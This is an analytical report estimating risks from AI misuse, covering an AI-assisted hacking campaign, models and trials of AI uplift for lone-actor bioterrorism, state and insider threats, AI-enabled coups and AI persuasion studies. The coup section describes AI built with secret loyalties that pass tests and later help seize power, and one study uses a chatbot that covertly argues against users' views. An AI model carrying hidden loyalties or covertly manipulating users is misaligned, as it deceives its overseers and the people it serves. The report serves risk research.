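Reports of a real breach appeared within days. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a suspected China-linked attacker used an AI-assisted exploit to take over 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), apparently describing the same breach on 28 October, counted 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The damage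 was serious for the victims but far smaller than the millions of attempts might have suggested. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

The episode fits the idea that there are many willing attackers but few reliable exploits. It is only weak evidence for GovAI's model, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if defenders had reacted more slowly. The historical base rate is also unstable because it rests on only two events. A third billion-dollar worm built on these flaws would have raised it by about half within days.

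## Biological attacks by individuals and small groups

Analysts have no past case of an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a small group, whereas they have two of billion-dollar computer worms. They can count people with the right training, study earlier attempts at biological terrorism, and test how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. But they have to guess how many people would attempt an attack and whether an outbreak would spread.

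### Past attacks and attempts

Terrorists have killed few people with biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a GovAI report, cites a count of nine deaths between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, of which 10 succeeded. The true success rate is probably lower, because failed attempts are less likely to be discovered.

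The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times with biological agents and turned to a chemical weapon instead. This suggests that money and commitment are not enough for a successful biological attack. But the cult was working in the 1990s, and some experts think the necessary skills have since become much easier to learn.

Public records also miss many attempts. For one well-known poison, they show about eight US cases this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti interviewed thought more than ten people a year in the US intended to use it.

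### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti's model covers attacks by one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. They make a contagious virus, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Larger groups, laboratory accidents and weapons that do not spread from person to person are all outside the model. It multiplies six parameters:

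expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police.
- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
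- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four differ by level of training. These are Righetti's baseline values, with their product in the last row:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
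| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of a release per year | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the chapter behind it treats these numbers as success rates, and the results fit only that reading. (The report's summary also gives 33% instead of 26%, which would raise the totals slightly.)

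The number of people is the best-supported parameter. Righetti started from US degree statistics, estimated how many graduates could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a worldwide figure. Even so, the 90% interval for PhDs runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. For people without specialist training, one panel put the chance of success between 0% and 5%, a larger survey implied about 1%, and a rough calculation from error rates in other technical work gave 0.02%. Success also depends on persistence. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Graduates who succeed today would mostly come from that persistent minority, so an AI would raise the overall rate much only if it got beginners to succeed within three to six months. Righetti based these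 figures on past terrorist plots and a survey, and checked them against gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

Estimates of people's willingness to attempt an attack are mostly guesswork. Past plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Publicly known plots to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti used as a rough comparison, are about ten times as common. Forecasts in the survey ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million graduates, and Righetti chose 0.03.

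Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic after a release by multiplying a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. But the first figure describes uncertainty about a fact that is the same for every attacker. If no known design could cause an epidemic, the chance is close to zero, and if one could, it is about 40% (50% times 80%). Survey answers on this point fell into a high and a low cluster, so a range of 10% to 40% around a best guess of 20% leaves out what many respondents believed.

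The model's figure of 2.5 million deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics, which is long but dominated by a few enormous events. Most of the averages Righetti compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. The range fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when Righetti excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

### Multiplying the values

The release probabilities in the table add up to 0.81% a year. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% a year, and multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year.

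Righetti then supposes that a future AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. In the model, laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 0.1% to 1% for others, and from 20% to 40% for PhDs. Righetti also doubles willingness in the two less trained groups, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed.

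| | Baseline | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, from multiplying | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Annual probability, as reported (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year, from multiplying | 4,100 | 28,000 |
| Deaths per year, as reported (90% interval) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The probabilities agree closely, but simple multiplication gives twice the reported deaths because Righetti's results are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, while the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean. The 90% interval for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal, as the report assumes, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.16% by the median gives 1,600 deaths a year, close to the reported 2,000.

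The difference between the median and the mean matters when weighing the cost of safeguards. Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but that figure is a median, and an expected value is a mean. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 60,000 with the AI. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a standard US government figure for the value of a life. The same calculation using the means would give more than $400 billion.

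### The parameters that matter most

Willingness among PhDs affects the annual probability most. PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, and Righetti's 90% interval for their willingness spans a factor of 100. The effect of each parameter is clearest when the others stay at their stated values:

| Parameter moved across its 90% interval | Annual probability | Deaths per year |
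|---|---|---|
| Willingness of PhDs (0.03 to 3 per million) | 0.05% to 1.2% | 1,300 to 31,000 |
| Laboratory success of PhDs (5% to 50%) | 0.07% to 0.34% | 1,800 to 8,600 |
| Deaths per epidemic (100,000 to 10 million) | no change | 160 to 16,000 |

If PhDs' willingness is at the top of its range, the baseline probability without the AI is higher than the model's central estimate with it. Expected deaths depend most on the number of deaths per epidemic.

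Nearly half of the modelled increase in risk comes from a guess that no laboratory can test, which is that AI would double the number of people who try. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, the annual probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. The improvements for PhDs and others bring it to 0.69%, and the assumed increase in willingness brings it to 1.1%. Better attack plans add nothing, because Righetti leaves *O* unchanged. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning is cancelled out because the graduates who needed AI to make a virus would be less capable than the unusually capable ones who can now make one unaided.

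With help from the AI, most of the modelled risk would come from people with less training than a PhD. The share from people with PhDs would fall from three quarters to about a fifth, even though their own chance of success in the laboratory would double.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median number of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These medians are weaker support for Righetti's estimates than they appear, because all the reviewers had read a draft containing those estimates and the reasoning behind them. Even so, some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same parameter did not overlap.

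### Testing beginners in the laboratory

Researchers can measure at least part of *L* by giving some beginners an AI and comparing them with others who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest such trial, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All had the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks that resemble parts of making a virus.

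Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

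The researchers later pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes a small benefit more plausible than none.

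AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner.

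| | People | Measure | Success with AI relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, planned comparison | 153 | All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled analysis | 153 | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The laboratory trial provides direct evidence on *L*, while the computer-based study covers only the knowledge that contributes to *L*. Neither provides evidence on how many people would try or whether a virus would spread.

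A standard calculation puts the difference between the two groups in the laboratory trial somewhere between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 points in favour of the AI group. The mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold of 10 points on these tasks. But the trial does not rule out smaller effects. If AI raised graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 8%, the modelled probability of an epidemic would more than double.

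The trial's 6.6% also cannot simply replace the model's 1%. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did the tasks separately, and did not have to obtain the materials. Most attended nearly every session, whereas Righetti expects most would-be attackers to give up early. These differences make success easier in the trial than in the model. But a determined attacker could work longer than eight weeks. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

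### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Beginners might have failed because some laboratory skills can be learned only by practice, in which case better AI might not help much. They might also have failed because the AI models gave poor advice, which newer models could correct.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the three tasks. The task began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group who started the task had chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill had therefore begun with a wrong choice, often after bad advice from an AI.

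Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This weakens the case for using the 2025 result as an estimate for current models. It doesn't show that the other participants would have succeeded at the same 41% rate with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

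### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for the overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

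The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team in April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert's estimate should then have moved to 1.5%.

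A later survey suggests that specialists did not raise their estimates that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters and experts before the results of the laboratory trial came out. AI had passed the virology test by then, but the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, so the difference in estimates does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. One explanation is that the first panel expected a high test score to come with more practical help than it did. The laboratory trial supports this explanation, because its participants could use o3 and still gained little.

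The same 77 people also overestimated the trial's completion rates. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

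Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result would change the forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. In Righetti's model, the probability would also double if AI made the two less trained groups five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else. The model's sevenfold increase requires a larger improvement, help for PhDs as well, and more people willing to try.

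The baselines agree less than their similar sizes suggest, because they cover different events. Righetti's 0.15% covers only deliberate attacks by a few people, but counts any resulting epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The institute's 0.3% also includes laboratory accidents and sets the threshold at 100,000 deaths. The estimates are also not independent, because Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey as one source for the model.

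The first panel was more optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their best models closed and resistant to jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In Righetti's model, DNA screening would lower *O*, and restrictions on the AI would limit the rise in *L*.

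### Limits of a clean record

Synthetic biology is about twenty years old. By the 3/*n* rule, twenty years without a deliberate epidemic put an upper limit of about 15% on the annual rate. That limit is a hundred times Righetti's baseline and far above the 1% in the AI scenario, so the record is too short to distinguish between the two, and twenty more years without an epidemic would not help much.

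The lack of such epidemics so far counts against some extreme combinations of values. Forecasts of how many PhDs would be willing to attempt an attack went as high as 100 per million per year. With the model's other values, that would mean an epidemic every two or three years, and the chance of twenty years without one would be less than 0.1%. The 100 per million forecast is therefore plausible only if attackers nearly always fail or the viruses would not spread.

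A quiet record also does not show why nothing has happened, and how dangerous AI would be depends largely on the reason. Suppose that 100 people try each year and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an epidemic. The annual risk is 0.1%, the same as if one person tried every hundred years with a 10% chance. If AI raised everyone's chance to 20%, there would be about 20 epidemics a year in the first case, while in the second the annual risk would only double to 0.2%.

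Counts of failed attempts could help tell these cases apart. If Righetti's rates of willingness also apply to people who could not succeed, they imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide spend at least a month trying to make a virus for this purpose, or roughly 50 over twenty years. Most would have no scientific training and would fail. Public records show far fewer attempts, but they would probably omit most of them. Police and intelligence agencies may know of more, so they are better able than outside researchers to check the least certain part of the model.

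## State programmes and insiders

Counts of past attacks are least useful for estimating the risk from governments and from insiders who misuse their access at work. Both groups already have most of the skill they need, but there are few such actors, they hide what they do, and their decisions depend on politics. There are past cases of both. For governments, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Germany used biological weapons against animals in the First World War and that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China in the Second.

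### Hidden programmes and trusted scientists

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Its scientists developed agents that resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist described the programme to the British after defecting in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. In 1985, a count of confirmed treaty violations would have missed the largest one.

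A state's decision to build or use biological weapons also depends on conditions that can change suddenly. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state has tried to make a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival, but warns that deterrence could give states a reason to try, especially if the biological weapons treaty broke down. In that case, the record of fifty quiet years under the treaty would be weak evidence about the risk soon after its collapse.

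The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had long experience with anthrax and worked where it was kept. Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Trials like theirs provide almost no evidence about how much it would help someone with that experience and access.

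Evidence about states' use of AI depends heavily on who can observe it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. As with ordinary cybercrime, the company could see this only because the hackers used its service.

Even a complete record would leave the rate very uncertain. Suppose that analysts know of two, three or twenty cases of some kind of attack in fifty years, and that such attacks occur independently at a constant rate:

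| Cases in 50 years | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one every 25 years | one every 141 years to one every 8 |
| 3 | one every 17 years | one every 61 years to one every 6 |
| 20 | one every 2.5 years | one every 3.8 years to one every 1.7 |

With two cases, the top of the interval is about 18 times the bottom. If only one case in three becomes public, the true rate is also three times the apparent one, and no one can determine that fraction from the public cases.

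### The dispute over a bioterrorism model

Analysts who cannot rely on past cases can ask experts how likely an adversary is to attack. The US Department of Homeland Security did this in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, like those used to assess nuclear reactors, in which experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices as well as for technical failures.

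In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that nobody use the model for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. The committee argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis, because adversaries watch the defences and choose accordingly.

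The committee had other complaints. DHS had published only relative scores, so officials couldn't tell whether the top-ranked risk was large or small. Its model of how disease spreads required data that did not exist. DHS also allowed for repeated attacks without changing its assumptions after the first one, although the committee thought a first attack would change all of them.

In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that its experts had considered the terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It said that only one of the supposed mathematical errors was real, and that this error had not affected the results. A simpler analysis had also confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The ranking therefore did not depend much on the method, but both analyses could have relied on the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists.

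Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the approach in more detail. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences and that tools such as game theory could help. But they regarded expected loss as a useful first indicator of risk, calculated as

risk = probability of attack × probability that an attack succeeds × consequences of success

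They saw no fundamental difference between a probability for a terrorist's decision and one for a natural hazard, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows.

### Adversaries who react

Committee member Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox challenged that claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that an estimate can change the behaviour it describes. Suppose that a government ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorists learn the ranking. If they avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there, and the bottom two because those look too difficult, they will choose the third. If they instead trust the government's judgement of what would work, they will choose the first, so even a random ranking would correctly predict their choice.

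Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so a simple analysis would recommend protecting heavily against B.

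But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. The expected deaths are then:

| | Attacker cannot test B | Attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, so an AI that helped attackers test their plans could change the best defence without making either of the two plans easier to carry out or more likely to work.

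Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox imagine a record of two types of attack, here called X and Y, by elite and ordinary terrorists:

| | Successful X attacks | Successful Y attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works about twice as often as X for both groups, and looks harder in the last row only because ordinary terrorists made most of the Y attacks. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against X. If this pushes attackers from X to Y, more of their attacks will succeed.

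Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that his own paper had identified. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he had not refuted any of their examples. They also thought that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge could be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

These examples refute the use of fixed attack probabilities, but not of all probabilities. A defender in the first example could estimate the chance that the attacker can test plan B, and protect both targets if that chance is above 62.5%. Evidence for such an estimate is hard to find. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders slightly worse than random guessing. Superforecasters have done better since, but mainly on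 questions about the following year.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case. In the example, that is light protection for both targets, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths instead of 180,000. The method needs a list of plausible cases but not their probabilities. A defender who lists too many extreme cases may spend heavily on attacks that nobody would attempt.

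### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game theory studies decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes how to apply game theory to bioterrorism. The simplest change is to keep the event tree but replace the probabilities at each terrorist decision with the choice that would cause the most expected damage.

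A fuller model has three stages. The defender first chooses investments *d*, such as stocks of vaccine, which the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses an attack *a*, and the defender responds with measures *m* that the earlier investments made possible. If *D* is the damage before the response and *M* is the damage that the response prevents, the defender solves

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [ *D*(*d*, *a*) − *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*) ]

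The calculation works backwards. It finds the best response to each attack, then the attack that does the most damage despite that response, and finally the investments that minimise the damage from the worst attack. The third-stage response can use only vaccines bought in the first stage.

Such a model needs a list of possible attacks and defences, both sides' budgets and technical limits, a damage estimate for every combination, and the attacker's goal. The committee assumed that terrorists want to maximise the damage that the defender wants to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as support. If terrorists want something else, the defender should do better than the model predicts.

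DHS objected that this overestimates how well terrorists can predict damage. Even the US government, after years of work on computer models, cannot always predict how much damage a biological attack would do, and terrorists have no such models. They choose according to the damage they expect, and there is no data on those expectations. The objection is a good one when the aim is to predict an attack, but it matters less for preparing for a bad one.

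The assumption fits states even less well. A government may want a weapon only to deter others, and a spy agency usually wants to copy files without anyone noticing. The committee also wanted to remove the stage of the DHS model that estimates how often attacks occur, so its alternatives show which attack would be worst but not how likely an attack is.

### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

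Analysts who leave out states because they cannot estimate those states' intentions may leave out most of the risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of *N* independent steps. In their model, more powerful actors are rarer but more likely to complete each step. An actor that completes each step with probability *s* completes the whole chain with probability *s* to the power of *N*.

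Suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step, while ten powerful ones each have a 90% chance. If all of them try once, the expected number of successes is:

| Steps | 10,000 weak actors | 10 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

A long chain stops nearly all the weak actors, so most of the risk comes from the few powerful ones. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their more general model, where weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. If each of the 10,000 weak actors had a one-in-10,000 chance at the hardest step, an AI that made every other step certain would give them only one expected success between them.

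*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to the many people and groups with few resources. It argues that many of them would like to cause a catastrophe and that the main obstacle has been technological, which AI could change. This argument is compatible with the risk-chain model if AI removes enough of the hard steps.

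The comparison also depends on what share of each group would try. If all the weak actors in the example try but only one powerful actor in a thousand does, the powerful actors' expected successes over six steps fall from 5.3 to 0.005, half the weak actors' total. Nobody knows what share of states would try. In the survey on computer worms, the median expert's estimate of leading states' willingness was more than ten times the researchers' own.

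### Seizing power with AI

The most extreme form of insider misuse would be a coup by the people who control the most advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider company executives, heads of state and military officials who use AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They describe three dangers:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
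- A developer could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which pass a military's tests and later help the developer take control.
- A few people could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves.

Past coups appear to be well documented. Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. If there were about 130 countries on average, the rate was roughly 2.5% per country per year. But coups have been rare in mature democracies, so this average would greatly overstate the past risk there.

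The low rate of coups in mature democracies may be just as misleading. Coup leaders have always needed many people to follow their orders, and soldiers who refuse can stop them. If AI systems did those people's work, the main reason for the low rate might disappear. The historical record is more relevant to ordinary coups in which AI only helps with planning or propaganda. Even so, AI could make these more common by causing unemployment and political turmoil.

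Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders might consider seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity, so the number of people who would try could depend on how powerful AI is and how well others guard against its misuse. They do not estimate that number. A model that multiplied a fixed number of plotters by their chance of success would leave out this dependence, as the DHS model left out terrorists' reactions to defences.

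### Capability, cost and exposure to theft

Analysts can still estimate what a state or insider *could* do by giving experts an AI without safeguards and comparing their work with that of experts who have only ordinary tools. Tests with the safeguards on would be a poor guide to state misuse, because a government may be able to steal a model or train its own.

Analysts can also estimate how AI would change the cost of a secret programme. Suppose the programme needs 200 specialists for three years at $150,000 a year each, or $90 million. If AI did half of their work, the government would save $45 million, less the cost of computing. That saving may matter little to a large state, but the programme would also have 100 fewer people who could defect and reveal it.

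Exposure to theft is measurable too. An AI company can count the employees who are able to copy its best model, and hire professional hackers to try to steal it. If 500 employees have access and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing the model, the chance of a theft is about 5% a year. The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess about employees' intent. But if the company reduces the number with access from 500 to 50, and those 50 are as likely to steal the model as the others, the risk falls by about 90% whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

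Similar estimates are possible for coups. Auditors can plant secret loyalties in test models and record how many other auditors find, and legislators can ask how many of a country's armed drones would obey a single person. Intelligence agencies may know more than outside analysts about what a leader wants, but they cannot observe a decision the leader has not yet made.

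## Persuasion and influence: measurable effects and unmeasured harms

In experiments, researchers can measure fairly precisely how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions. They know much less about how many opinions AI changes elsewhere, and almost nothing about how much this harms elections, trust or public debate.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a conversation in which an AI argues for the statement or to a control group, whose members might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck probably comes from the persuasive conversation.

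Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who talked to the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect is 12 points rather than 14, because answers drift a little even without any attempt at persuasion. Asking both groups again weeks or months later shows how much of the effect has decayed.

Some studies instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy. The two measures can differ a lot. If everyone moves from 30 to 42 on the scale, the average rises by 12 points, but the share of supporters stays the same because nobody has crossed the midpoint.

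### AI against champion debaters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports what is probably the largest study of this kind. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models, which moved their views by about 10 points on average, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger. Telling it to use many facts also helped, while tailoring its arguments to each person made little difference. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, and for one model 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

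Instructing a model to pack in facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that this instruction reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy statements by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

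| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It typically replied with 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

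In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of these effects wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared in a follow-up after about four and a half months.

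### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation, which most voters would not do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

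Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The relative gap is smaller in standard deviations, which allow for how widely people's answers vary. On that scale the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The result is strong evidence that a large effect in a survey need not carry over to ordinary use. The reason the covert effect was so small is less clear. Covert arguments may be weak, or the policy may rarely have come up. In that case, a chatbot that raised the topic itself might have more influence, although more users might notice.

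### From one conversation to public opinion

To estimate the effect on a whole population, one has to allow for people who never have the conversation, for decay and for arguments on the other side. A simple version is

net change in support = E × R × P × (1 − C)

- *E* is the immediate effect on people who have the conversation, in percentage points.
- *R* is the share of voters who have it.
- *P* is the share of the effect that persists until the vote.
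- *C* is the share that counter-persuasion cancels.

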